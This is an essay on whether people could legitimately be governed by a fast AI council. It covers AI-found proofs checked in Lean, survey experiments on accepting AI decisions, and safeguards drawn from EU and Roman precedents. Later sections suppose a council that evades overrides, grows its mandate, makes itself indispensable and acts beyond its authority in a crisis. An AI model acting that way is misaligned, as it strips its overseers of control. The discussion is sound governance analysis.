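Mathematicians already trust results that they have not followed, including some that AI produced. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle with a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. The puzzle is to determine whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches allow about 1,000 settings, and a few hundred allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Impagliazzo and Paturi conjectured that the time any method needs grows exponentially with the number of switches, but the AI found a method whose time grows more slowly.

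Two days later, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that "it is safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast," though he had not verified the proof himself.

He had good reason to be confident. OpenAI had published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Anyone can rerun the checker, and it is far simpler than the AI that found the proof. Checking a proof takes much less ability than finding one, so the third step of Rost's regress does not hold here. Two other computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had also posted simpler proofs by then.

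Experts relied on one another in this way long before AI. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding some famous results and trusted their authors and other readers. He also recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student in 1985 checking every step of a difficult proof. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none, so he could vouch for the proof but not explain why it worked.

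A small version of the regress remains even here. The checker establishes that a proof supports a formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the announcement claims, as Popular AI points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026). For Anthropic's own refutation of the hypothesis, AI models rather than a mechanical check compared the Lean proof with the printed one, according to the company's paper as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

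This casts no doubt on the result. People can finish the checking themselves, because the hypothesis fits in one sentence and an expert can read its formal version in one sitting. Fortnow, for instance, noted that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper does.

### Which policies resemble a proof

The switch puzzle also shows which of a council's claims citizens could check. Anyone can check a proposed setting against every rule on the list, but there may be no short way to confirm a claim that no setting works.

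Passengers could check an AI council's railway timetable without knowing how the council arrived at it. Citizens could list their demands in advance, such as a train every half hour, ten minutes for each connection and no driver on shift for more than eight hours, and a passengers' group could test the timetable against the list on a laptop. Citizens could also check that a budget adds up, or that a benefits reform leaves no household now receiving benefits with less money. In each case they set the standard first, and checking whether a result meets it is much easier than finding one that does.

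The claim that no other government would do better is like the claim that no setting works, because it covers every arrangement people might have adopted, including those they have never tried. Instrumentalists need this claim. Citizens could collect evidence for it from trials and forecasts, but they could not verify it with a checker.

Most policy questions also depend on facts about the world, which no proof checker can supply. Lean could confirm that the case for a reading reform followed from its stated assumptions, but those assumptions would still have to be tested with children in classrooms.

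Writing down the standard can be hard even when everyone agrees on it. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a step in a well-known proof that Fortnow considers so obviously true that he had not mentioned it when he published the proof in 2025. The step requires only that a computer can carry out a few simple operations quickly, yet he found it very complicated to put into Lean. (OpenAI then released a Lean proof of a harder result of this type, so the obstacle may not last.)

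For laws, the difficulty goes beyond programming. Citizens who told the council to evict nobody without a hearing would have to specify whether five minutes by video counts, and whether the tenant must understand the language. Each answer is a judgement about what hearings are for. A checker could then certify that every eviction met the written definition, even if the council had spent centuries finding evictions that met it but that no citizen would have called fair. Rost's problem of the measure would then recur in the wording of the rule.

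Even computer scientists want more than a certificate. In *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, 许 (2026) reports for China Science Daily that Impagliazzo found the first version of OpenAI's proof completely unreadable. The outside experts wrote a clearer version before the proof's release and plan to produce one that people can read in full.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will require a video explaining each paper submitted for 2027. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers reason that AI now lets people make progress on important problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them, and that such people could not answer questions about their own papers. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes, and an author must appear in it and personally present the work. Reviewers need not watch it, but they may reject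 a paper because the talk is poor, even if the paper is technically strong.

Explaining each act in a 20-minute video would take 333 hours of video for one calendar day's acts, so slow citizens could ask the council for very few explanations. They would also depend on those explanations far more than STOC's reviewers do. A machine may have checked a mathematician's proof even if the talk about it is dull. Citizens have no such way to check the council's explanation of a new inheritance tax, and the results that could prove it wrong may be years away.

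## What people accept: experiments and first cases

Most people obey laws they have never read, so citizens might also accept a fast council whose results they could not check. Surveys and experiments can measure that acceptance as perceived legitimacy. Nobody can survey people who live under a fast council, but researchers have asked people to judge public decisions in which AI took part. Others have tested how much people care about procedure once they know whether a decision went their way.

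### One budget and three ways of deciding it

In April 2019, researchers randomly assigned 572 members of a German online panel to read one of three texts, each about 250 words long, on how the EU divides its annual budget. One described current practice, in which EU politicians make the decision. In another, an AI system decided alone. In the third, the AI system made proposals and politicians chose among them.

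Respondents then gave ratings on five-point scales. For input, they said whether people like them could influence the decision. For throughput, they said whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output, they said whether the process would achieve goals such as better transport links and a cleaner environment and, separately, whether they agreed with the decision. The table shows how far the average ratings differed from those for politicians deciding alone.

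| | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians choose |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Throughput | 0.35 lower | no significant difference |
| Reaching the goals | 0.22 lower | no significant difference |
| Agreement with the decision | 0.35 lower | no significant difference |

The researchers expected AI to score higher than politicians on output legitimacy because people often think of computers as objective, but AI came last on every measure.

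The output ratings are the most surprising, because every respondent saw the same pie chart, yet people who believed that an algorithm had drawn up the budget liked the spending less. Citizens might similarly rate a pension reform lower if a council passed it than if a parliament did. But respondents could only guess at the budget's effects. Who made the decision might matter less when people can feel the results, such as a shorter wait for an operation.

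The differences were moderate, and the politicians also scored low, averaging 1.9 out of 5 for input. The panel consisted of unpaid volunteers, 59 per cent of whom had been through higher education, so the figures do not represent Germans in general. The text also never told respondents what the AI system would count as a good budget. Some of them may have objected more to the decision-maker's unknown goals than to its being a machine. Citizens too slow to follow the council could partly meet that objection by setting its goals themselves.

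### AI as an adviser

People object much less to AI that only advises. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, adapted the budget experiment to an ongoing German dispute over where to build wind turbines. They surveyed 1,205 people in the summer of 2022, with quotas to match the population's age, gender and education. Half read that AI had proposed the sites, based on technical and geographical data and figures on local acceptance. The other half read that a citizens' council had chosen them. In both cases the regional authority had to approve the choice.

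The AI arrangement scored 0.23 points lower on input but did not differ significantly on throughput or either part of output. The citizens' council in the human arrangement may explain the gap as well as the AI does. Lünich and colleagues point out that German planners do not routinely use such councils, so the human arrangement offered more participation than people normally get. They think the gap might have been smaller if they had compared AI with ordinary administration.

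They also tested whether a sense of emergency would make AI more acceptable. Half of each group read a quotation from the economy minister, Robert Habeck, who described energy as a weapon in an economic conflict. Political scientists call this securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people will accept extraordinary measures. The quotation had no significant effect on any rating.

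That result is only weak evidence against the hope that citizens would welcome a fast council in a crisis. The survey took place during a real energy crisis, and even respondents who had not read the quotation thought security played some part in the decision. Lünich and colleagues say that people may be loyal to democratic procedure even in a crisis, or that the quotation may have told them nothing new.

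People also accept wind turbines more readily in the abstract than near their homes. Lünich and colleagues cite research in which half of Germans accepted onshore wind farms in general, but only 35 per cent accepted one within 500 metres of their home. Scharpf's question about legitimacy concerns people who lose by a decision, but most people who rate a hypothetical decision lose nothing by it.

In three studies reported in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?*, Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen (2024) found that British respondents also preferred AI to advise politicians, citizens and human experts rather than decide by itself, and wanted it to have considerably less weight than any of these groups. They accepted AI more readily on less ideologically charged matters. This roughly matches Majone and Tucker's view that independent bodies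 may settle technical questions but not contested ones.

*Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services* showed 20 people a prototype of a welfare service that used AI, and most reacted well. Their reasons included trust in the government, human involvement in decisions and openness about the data and the model's logic. A council that had lost any of these might not get the same reaction.

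Someone who accepts AI as an adviser assumes that a person considers the advice. If 50 officials shared the work of approving the council's 1,000 acts each day, each would have 24 minutes per act in an eight-hour day, but the debate behind an act takes 4.8 hours to read. This would look like the arrangement that Germans rated almost as highly as human decisions, but the officials would mostly be approving acts based on summaries.

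Opinion about AI may also have changed since these surveys. Both German experiments took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and few respondents would have talked to a capable AI system by then. People who now use one every day might trust it more, or might have learned where it fails.

### Getting the decision one wanted

In the wind-farm survey, people's views on wind power mattered far more than who chose the sites. Respondents who were one point more favourable to wind power on a five-point scale agreed about 0.9 points more with the decision to build turbines. Whether AI or a citizens' council had chosen the sites changed agreement by less than 0.1 points, which was not significant.

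Political scientists in Sweden found a similar pattern in 28 experiments on ordinary politics. In many, people read that their town had decided for or against banning religious symbols in schools, and that the decision came from a referendum, elected politicians or expert administrators. In others, the researchers gave school classes an average of $290 to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and varied how the class chose. All participants said beforehand which result they wanted, and afterwards how willing they were to accept the decision.

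Getting the result they preferred raised people's acceptance about twice as much as letting them vote on the matter directly. Whether experts or elected politicians decided rarely made a difference. In the last experiment, 1,001 Swedish adults judged a local ban on begging. The result had a large effect on their acceptance, while the choice between a referendum and a decision by the elected council had a small effect that was not statistically significant.

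Swedes may accept a decision by unelected experts as readily as one by elected politicians, but this is limited evidence that they don't care much who governs them, or that they would accept the fast council. The experts in these experiments were local school administrators. They chose between two options that everyone understood, in a town that still had elected politicians.

The findings also support instrumentalism less than they seem to, because a "favourable" result in these experiments is one the person already wanted, not necessarily a good one. Suppose the council raises a fuel tax that will leave almost everyone better off within five years, and 60 per cent of citizens oppose it. The Swedish evidence suggests that most of these opponents would be reluctant to accept the tax, and would more readily accept a foolish tax cut. For the many acts on which they had no prior preference,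 citizens would probably rely on the council's general reputation.

In 25 of the 27 main experiments, people who got the result they wanted also thought the procedure was fairer. In the German budget experiment, the procedure affected opinions of the result, as changing who decided lowered people's opinion of the same result. People do not seem to separate process from result as sharply as the theory does. A poll finding that slow citizens think the council's procedures are fair might therefore show only that they liked its recent decisions.

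The Swedish researchers limit their claim to single decisions. They think fair procedures may still help build trust in a government over many years, even if they do little to make people accept a particular decision that goes against them.

### When participation still counts

Procedure matters in its own right when people choose between whole systems of government. In *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance*, Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski (2019) asked 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to judge possible ways of governing their region. They randomly varied how much say citizens had, how good the procedures were, how well the policies worked and how much authority the governing body held. This method, a conjoint experiment, let them estimate how much each feature mattered by itself.

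Good policies mattered most, but participation and good procedure also made a system more attractive, largely regardless of how well its policies worked. This contradicts the theory of "stealth democracy", which holds that people care about procedure mainly when results disappoint them. If Strebel and colleagues are right, slow citizens would still want a say even if the council governed well.

Participation also mattered somewhat more for bodies with a great deal of formal authority, but procedure mattered no more for them than for others. A council that governed everything would hold more authority than any regional body in the experiment. People would therefore probably want a say in its decisions even more strongly, and the council would be least able to give them one.

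People may want a say only because it gets them the results they prefer. Engel, Mittone and Morreale (2023) tested this in *Outcomes or participation?* Participants earned money from a tedious task and owed a 30 per cent tax on it, although nobody checked whether they paid and evasion carried no penalty. The tax went to one or more of ten organisations, including some the researchers chose because students were unlikely to support them. By default, the recipient was chosen at random. Participants could offer part of their earnings to switch to a system in which their own approval counted.

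Many participants offered to pay a substantial sum. They offered most for a system that shared the money among the organisations in proportion to the approvals each had received, and less for systems that favoured the most popular ones. But almost all of this willingness to pay came from people who expected the popular organisations to be ones they approved of themselves, so they were paying for a result they wanted. In his later paper on AI and legitimacy, Engel concludes that they sought input "as a technology to achieve output legitimacy".

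The 2023 paper also reports that people paid more tax when they had a say, and that the match between the recipients they wanted and those they expected explained only part of the increase. Having some influence seems to have made the tax more acceptable even to people who expected to lose.

This distinction matters for voting proxies, which predict what their owners want. An accurate predictor would give people nearly everything they want from having a say if they care only about getting their preferred results, but not if they also value taking part. The tax experiment suggests that a predictor could satisfy most of the demand for a say, though the participants were students handling small sums in a laboratory.

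Results outside the laboratory are mixed. In *Voice and Punishment*, an online experiment in 50 countries, people became more willing to pay taxes when they could tell the government how they wanted the money spent. *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states* describes a scheme that let residents help set a budget. Participants came to see the government as more legitimate, and this effect lasted, but they did not pay more tax overall. Supporters of the governing party became much more willing to pay and its opponents less so.

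Telling people about good results also has an uncertain effect. Engel and colleagues describe several trials in which tax authorities wrote to people about what their taxes paid for. The letters did not raise payments in Minnesota or Argentina. In Norway, one worked on people who probably had foreign income, and in Britain, one had a small effect on people who were late with their returns. A council that sent every household a list of its achievements could not expect much from the list alone.

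### Speed and a long record

None of these experiments tested how people react to the council's speed. Respondents judged a single decision that they could understand in a few minutes. Someone who is happy for AI to propose sites for wind turbines might feel differently about a body that makes a thousand decisions a day.

Researchers could test part of this cheaply with a survey. Suppose the council debates a housing law for a year of its own time, which is less than nine hours of calendar time. Researchers could tell one group of respondents that officials debated the law for a year, and another that it passed within nine hours of its introduction. Both statements would be true. If people trusted the law less after reading about the nine hours, acceptance of the council would depend heavily on whether its spokesmen reported the council's time or calendar time. To test the effect of volume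 as well, researchers could tell some respondents about a single law and others that it was one of a thousand passed that day.

The effect of years of good government is much harder to test. A researcher can write "this council has governed well for ten years" in a survey, but would learn only how people react to the claim. The budget experiment did not include even a claim like this, and its AI had no record. In separate trials, an algorithm that decided where refugees should settle appears to have raised their employment rates by 40 to 70 per cent. Respondents who knew of such a success might have rated the budget AI higher.

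People who lived under the council might come to accept it as they accept a central bank, out of habit and because no disaster has happened. But Engel warns that trust is easy to destroy and hard to build, and that the public may never notice good government. If citizens saw a scandal every 100 days, they might lose trust faster than good results restored it. To find out, researchers would have to interview the same people for years in places where a council actually governed.

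### A minister in name

No country has yet come close to having a governing body too fast for its citizens to follow. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI assistant that was supposed to keep corruption out of public contracts. A little over a year later, Diella still had the title but no power to decide. The government's Media and Information Agency reported in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* that Rama, launching a new centralised purchasing system, said technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions.

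Even this supporting role was only beginning. In *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the agency had reported the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, as saying that the government aimed to bring AI into public purchasing by the autumn of the following year. In October 2026 Abc News's *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported her as saying that AI would be used from that autumn. Diella introduced the new purchasing system in a video message, according to 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026), and Rama has announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work beside it.

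The reception was partly hostile. The journalist Katerina Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle public money. The Albanian news site 24 ore, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported in *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit* that the agency that built Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders. Both complaints concern the people behind the software more than the software. Citizens too slow to judge a council's reasoning would probably also scrutinize the company that trained its members and the politicians who installed them.

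In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved an office that would use AI to help draft and review laws, and expected this to cut the time needed by up to 70 per cent. With the full cut, a law that used to take a year would take about 110 days, which is still slow enough for a citizen to follow. The plan as announced covered drafting, so the country's rulers would still issue the laws.

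Neither case shows whether people would accept rule by AI, because humans kept the final decision in both. Both governments used AI in the role that respondents in Germany and Britain found easiest to accept, although Albania also gave its AI a minister's title.

### Good performance without recognition

Citizens might reject a council even if it did everything well. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Gilad Abiri warns of AI systems that "perform yet lack legitimacy" and so provoke resistance, regulatory backlash and paralysis. Abiri means perceived legitimacy, and distinguishes it from alignment, which concerns whether a system safely pursues the right objectives. Even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy if people did not recognise its right to set those objectives.

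Abiri's main evidence is social media. The platforms let far more people publish and organise than newspapers and broadcasters did, yet users and governments increasingly asked why a few companies should decide who gets heard. Meta responded by setting up an Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what to remove and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks such a body can make the decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify Meta's power to make them.

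The example is less clear-cut than he suggests. Many critics also thought the platforms performed badly, for instance by spreading false information, so their anger may have been partly about results. The budget experiment separates process from results better, since respondents gave the same budget lower marks when AI had decided it alone.

Abiri proposes three ways for the law to help AI systems gain recognition. Institutions that people already regard as authoritative should make the rules for AI. The rules and the reasons for them should come in a form familiar to the people they affect. People should have a real chance to challenge a decision before an impartial reviewer, who can correct the rule as well as the result.

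A fast council could satisfy the first proposal if an elected parliament set it up and wrote its mandate, and the second if people could understand its reasons. The third would be much harder to satisfy, because human reviewers could not keep up.

All of this could win the council recognition without giving it the right to rule. Engel notes that governments already manage how the public sees them and could use AI to tailor their persuasion to each citizen. If 90 per cent of slow citizens told a pollster that the council ruled rightfully, we could not tell from the poll whether they were responding to good government or to effective advertising.

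A poll in which 90 per cent rejected the council would be more informative, because the council would have no motive to produce that answer and could not have produced it by flattery. Widespread rejection would also damage the council's results, since most laws work only if people comply without police present. An instrumentalist would have to count that damage against the council, even if every citizen who rejected it was mistaken.

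## Limited mandates, waiting periods and the power to reverse

A constitution could let a fast council make binding decisions on some matters because citizens, though slower, had kept control of others. Rost describes such an arrangement for a superhuman AI. The constitution would limit the AI's authority to a stated domain, such as checking whether countries keep to a treaty. Other levels of government would keep full authority over everything they had not explicitly transferred. Human institutions could constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the AI's role, and its mandate would end unless they periodically renewed it. Rost presents these as the conditions for calling such an authority bounded, without recommending it, and assumes that the system at least tries to do its job.

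These conditions include three safeguards that citizens could use even if they are slower than their rulers: a limited list of subjects, expiry unless renewed, and a power to repeal or suspend. Rost's ruler is cleverer than people but not necessarily faster. Citizens of a fast council would need a fourth safeguard, a waiting period before acts take effect.

### A list of subjects

A limited list restores input legitimacy, because citizens can consent to it at their own pace. The council can act without delay on the matters listed, but decisions on everything else are delayed. If the list included payment fraud but not tenancy law, fast subjects who wanted fairer rents would wait centuries of their own time for a human parliament to act.

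Citizens could shorten such delays by defining the list partly by who is affected. The council could regulate the rents that fast subjects pay one another, and parliament could regulate everyone else's. Majone and Tucker would still object to an unelected body deciding who gains and who loses, so fast subjects would probably have to elect the officials who made those decisions.

Any list of responsibilities has unclear boundaries. Rost argues that complex problems do not divide neatly, and that a system good at spotting connections has a reason to extend its reach in the name of coordination. A council responsible for payment fraud might ask for control of identity documents, then of the register of residents, and then of the rules on who counts as a resident, and each step would help to stop fraud.

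Rost suggests that independent reviewers could enforce the boundary, but human reviewers would soon fall behind. If one act in 100 lay near the edge of the list, ten disputes would arise every day. A court that settled two a week would have a 34-year backlog after the first year, and the list would have little practical effect. Citizens could avoid this with a rule that a disputed act has no effect until the court approves it. The council would then have good reason to stay well inside its limits, although the court would need a quick way to dismiss frivolous challenges.

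### Eight weeks, or 153 years

A waiting period would let citizens stop a particular act before it bound them. The European Union has one for its laws. Under its protocol on national parliaments (2016), EU lawmakers may not agree on a draft until the national parliaments have had it for eight weeks.

A companion protocol, the European Union's *On the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2016), allows those parliaments to object that the draft breaches subsidiarity, the principle that the Union should act only where its member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Each national parliament has two votes. If the objections represent a third of all the votes, the Commission must review the draft, but it may keep the text unchanged if it gives reasons. EU politicians call this a "yellow card".

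National parliaments issued the first yellow card in 2012, against the Commission's Monti II proposal. Trade unions feared that recent court rulings had put companies' freedom to operate across borders above the right to strike. The Commission wanted to make clear that neither took priority, but many parliamentarians thought its draft would restrict strikes.

Cooper (2015), in *The story of the first ‘yellow card’*, describes how the parliaments used their eight weeks, which began on 27 March. Eva Kjer Hansen, who chaired the Danish parliament's European affairs committee, saw that every Danish party opposed the draft and set out to collect the votes. The Danes translated their objection into English for a conference in Copenhagen in late April, where they lobbied other delegations. The parliaments' representatives in Brussels kept a running count. On the morning of 22 May, the last day,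 the objectors had 17 of the 18 votes they needed. A Belgian committee supplied the eighteenth around three in the afternoon, and the Dutch lower house brought the total to 19 around seven.

Twelve parliamentary chambers had objected, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in September. In its *Annual Report 2012 on Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2013), the Commission denied any breach of subsidiarity and said the proposal was unlikely to win enough support from the European Parliament and national governments. Rost thinks the objection succeeded only because the politics already favoured withdrawal. Cooper agrees that the proposal would probably have failed anyway, but thinks the parliaments were the immediate cause of its defeat because they forced the Commission to decide at once. The explanations overlap because national parliaments also supervise the governments whose support the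 proposal lacked.

Scholars also disagree about what such objections are for. Rost cites Fabbrini and Granat, who complain that the parliaments mostly attacked the proposal's political merits, although the procedure covers only subsidiarity. Goldoni (2014), in *The Early Warning System and the Monti II Regulation*, argues for a political interpretation. A legal check restores throughput legitimacy because outsiders confirm that the Commission has kept to the rules, while a political one restores some input legitimacy because elected chambers can say that they do not want the law. Citizens who cannot keep up with a fast council would need the political version, since the council could probably satisfy any legal test on paper.

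Eight weeks would be far more costly at the council's speed:

56 days × 1,000 = 56,000 days, or about 153 years.

The council could spend those years preparing an answer to every possible objection. Citizens could prevent this by pausing the nine officials, but fast subjects would still live through the 153 years, without a government able to respond to events. It would be better to seal the draft and let the council carry on with other work.

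Faster translation and vote counting might shorten the wait, but members of parliament would still need time to read, meet and argue. Even a one-day wait would be long for fast subjects, so a waiting period is practical mainly for acts that mostly affect slow citizens, such as a change in their pension age.

The EU's experience since 2012 suggests that the procedure could easily become a formality. The European Parliament, in *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), counted three yellow cards since 2009, of which only the first led to a withdrawal. It saw little evidence that objections significantly change the Commission's proposals, and warned against reducing subsidiarity checks to "a mere box-ticking exercise". It also asked to extend the review period from eight weeks to twelve, which would be 230 years for the council.

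EU lawmakers may skip the wait in urgent cases if they give reasons. A fast council could honestly claim that almost everything was urgent, because few problems can wait 153 years of its own time. It could also review an objection for two days of its own time and confirm the original draft within three minutes. Citizens would therefore need objections that block an act or pass the decision to another body. The EU has a weak version of this. If objections reach a majority of the votes and the Commission keeps its proposal, the European Parliament or 55 per cent of national governments can end it. Objections have never reached that majority.

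### Six months in Rome

If the council's mandate expired unless citizens renewed it, they could end its rule by doing nothing. Each renewal would also give the council fresh consent, a form of input legitimacy. The Roman Republic set a similar time limit on its most powerful emergency office.

Devereaux (2022), in *The Roman Dictatorship*, counts about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, none of which led to a seizure of the state. One of the two consuls, Rome's chief magistrates, named each dictator for a particular task, usually a military campaign. The dictator's term ended when he finished the task or after six months, whichever came first. Dictators could propose laws to the voting assemblies but could not make them alone. Rost describes their mandate as preserving the constitutional order without altering it. Cincinnatus resigned after 15 days, and Devereaux says giving up power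 early was normal, because a dictator gained more credit by ending a crisis quickly than by staying on.

The office then lapsed for more than a century. In 82 BC Lucius Cornelius Sulla, whose army had just taken Rome, had an assembly make him dictator with no time limit. He could make laws by decree, and he was the first dictator given the task of reforming the constitution. Julius Caesar took similar powers in 49 BC and had them renewed until 44 BC, when he became dictator for life. Assassins killed him a month later.

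Devereaux regards this as a new office under an old name and concludes, "It is the guardrails, not the office, that matter." During a customary dictatorship, the other magistrates stayed in office, the dictator had no authority over the tribunes, who protected ordinary citizens, and he did not command an army long enough to turn it against the state. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* describes the Roman dictatorship as "widely cited but ill understood" and similarly treats formal laws as only one of several restraints on power.

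The last of these guardrails depends on time. Six calendar months would give the fast council 500 years to win the loyalty of the fast subjects who ran the payment system or the power grid. To limit it to six months of its own time, citizens would have to reappoint it every four hours and 23 minutes. In the chapter *Why the creation of the Decemvirate in Rome*, Niccolò Machiavelli discusses ten citizens whom the Romans freely chose to make their laws and who became tyrants. He concludes that unrestricted power for a year or more is always dangerous, a limit the council would reach in less than nine hours.

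Slow citizens would therefore have to rely on the other guardrails. Their parliament and courts would have to stay in office, outside the council's control, and the council could not be allowed to change the constitution.

Yearly expiry would do little to slow governing bodies, since a one-year mandate would feel like 1,000 years to fast subjects. The burden would fall on slow citizens, who could not plan their retirement around rules that might lapse next January.

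Individual acts could also lapse after a year unless parliament renewed them. If parliament examined ten a week, it could renew at most about 520 of the year's 365,000 acts. Many of the others, such as an order to freeze an account, would already have had their effect. The council would have to choose which acts to submit, and parliament could refuse to renew any of them.

Parliament might well extend all 365,000 acts in one vote if hospitals and banks had come to depend on them, and renewal would then be a formality. A council that made itself indispensable could get the kind of vote for which Sulla needed an army. Parliament could realistically refuse only if the constitution specified which older rules would return when a mandate lapsed, and if some human body had enough practice to apply them.

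### Undoing an act

A power to repeal or suspend acts restores accountability, a part of throughput legitimacy, because it lets a slow body impose consequences on a fast one. It also reduces domination if people can use it in practice. It doesn't slow decisions until it is used, but it gets harder to use with every hour that passes.

Suppose one in every 1,000 later acts, or one a day, relies on a particular tax rule. If parliament suspended the rule after a day, it would disturb one other act. After eight weeks it would disturb 56, and after a year 365, many of which would have other acts relying on them. The council could keep a public register of these links so that parliament could see which acts a suspension would disturb. The law could also forbid the council to pass a similar measure again without parliament's consent, though a court would have to decide what counted as similar.

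Rost adds that an override must not require abilities its holders lack. The simplest override would restore all law as it stood on an earlier date, so nobody would have to understand the acts it cancelled. But going back one month would cancel 30,000 acts, including the good ones, which amounts to 83 years of law for fast subjects. Parliament would be very reluctant to do that, and the council would know it.

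Regular practice would make the power to reverse acts more credible. The lottery that suspends some acts to test forecasters could also show whether anyone can remove an act without causing damage. If removing a minor shipping rule stopped the ports for a week, citizens would learn that they had less control than the constitution gives them on paper.

A superhuman council would also have to submit to the override. Rost sees three ways this could happen, each with a problem. The council might value accepting correction, but giving an AI the right values is the unsolved alignment problem. Its design might make evasion impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system that capable. Or it might be too weak to evade control, but then it would lack the abilities that justified appointing it. Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that the council would accept limits because it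 recognised that it governs better when people trust it. Emulated officials would be no cleverer than their guards, but they would have lifetimes to look for a way to evade them.

### When the council keeps doing better

Even if the council obeyed every limit, voters might remove those limits. Rost expects legislatures that see a superhuman body perform well in one domain to hand it others. If parliament gave up one of its twenty subjects every two years, the council would hold half of them after twenty years. Every transfer would have been lawful, and each might have looked sensible at the time.

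With each transfer, parliament would also lose experienced staff and its members would get less practice, so its remaining work might get worse. The next comparison would then favour the council even more.

A crisis could speed this up. Suppose the council closed the airports without authority during an epidemic and saved thousands of lives. Few politicians would want to punish it, and most would probably approve the closure afterwards. The council could then cite that approval in the next emergency.

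Rost proposes a rigid constitution, which would slow voluntary transfers, and crisis rules written in advance. For example, adding a subject to the list could require two parliamentary votes with a general election between them, while removing one could require a single vote. Emergency measures outside the list could lapse after a fortnight, which is 38 years for the council, and parliament could be required to wait a year after any emergency before extending the list. Rost thinks good institutional design might solve the problem of expanding mandates.

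An instrumentalist would ask why citizens should resist a transfer of power that would improve their lives. Drawing on the philosopher Andreas Follesdal, Rost answers that self-government has a value of its own, so communities may prefer it even where a higher authority would do better. An instrumentalist who rejects this answer still has a reason to keep parliament governing. If it stopped, citizens would have nothing to compare the council with and nobody practised enough to replace it.

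That argument justifies keeping some subjects with slow bodies, but not all. If parliament ran the schools worse than the council would, pupils would get a worse education so that parliament could practise governing. Citizens could limit the harm by keeping only a few subjects for this purpose and choosing ones where mistakes do little damage.

### What nobody can take back

Expiry and repeal do not help against an irreversible act. An execution is the clearest example. Publishing the recipe for a dangerous pathogen is another, because people who have read it will still know it after it is withdrawn.

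In the Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to create more such decisions. Machines could enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both countries came to regret it. People might alter their own desires so thoroughly that they never wanted to change back. Whoever first settled another star system might be able to defend it against all later arrivals. If every copy of a digital mind had a vote, the minds that copied themselves fastest would hold most of the power and could vote against any repeal.

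A good record on ordinary acts would not show that the council could safely take irreversible decisions. Suppose it performs 1,000 acts a day, makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000, and usually corrects it the same day. If one act in 1,000 were irreversible, it would take 365 irreversible decisions a year. At the same error rate, it would make a permanent mistake about every 2.7 years, or about 29 in an 80-year life. The council might take more care over irreversible acts, but citizens could not learn this from the mistakes it had corrected.

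In some of these cases, deciding slowly also does little harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international ban, at least a temporary one, on sending probes to settle other stars, to give people time to decide how to govern settlement. They estimate that probes would take 30 billion years to reach most of the accessible galaxies, so a century of discussion would add very little. Fast subjects would experience that century as 100,000 years, but the delay would not cause any of them to lose a home or go without food.

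In other cases the delay is itself irreversible. Suppose emulated subjects petition for the right to vote, and slow citizens take eight weeks to decide. That is longer than an emulated person's career, so every petitioner would be retired or gone before the answer came. For them, being denied a vote during the deliberation would be a final decision.

One possible rule would let the council act quickly to keep a choice open but not to close it. During an outbreak it could seal a laboratory, but not destroy the only sample from which scientists might make a vaccine. It could give emulated subjects a provisional vote on matters that affected only them, while the constitution left their place in the national electorate undecided. The rule would not cover cases where every option is irreversible. If an infected ship were about to dock and the council could save the port only by sinking it, somebody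 would have to choose before a parliament could meet.

The council could also cause irreversible change through a series of acts that each looked harmless. It might close one small hospital a month until nobody remembered how to run one without its help. Citizens could require a plan for reversing each major act, with a cost and a deadline, and send any act without a credible plan to a slow body. Human engineers and doctors would have to judge some of those plans, because the council would have an interest in making reversal look easy.

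The slow body would need to include fast subjects, since permanent decisions would bind them too. Its procedure would need to leave both fast and slow subjects time to think. The delay would burden fast subjects most, so it would be hard to justify making them wait for decisions that affected nobody else.

The case for slow procedures is strongest for the rules on who appoints the council, what it may decide and how people can dismiss it. Even a superb fifty-year record would be a poor guide to a council that had aged 50,000 years in that time. Citizens who let the council abolish their power to dismiss it could do nothing if its results got worse. A long record of sound advice could, however, reasonably persuade people to decide sooner on a treaty or a settlement on Mars.
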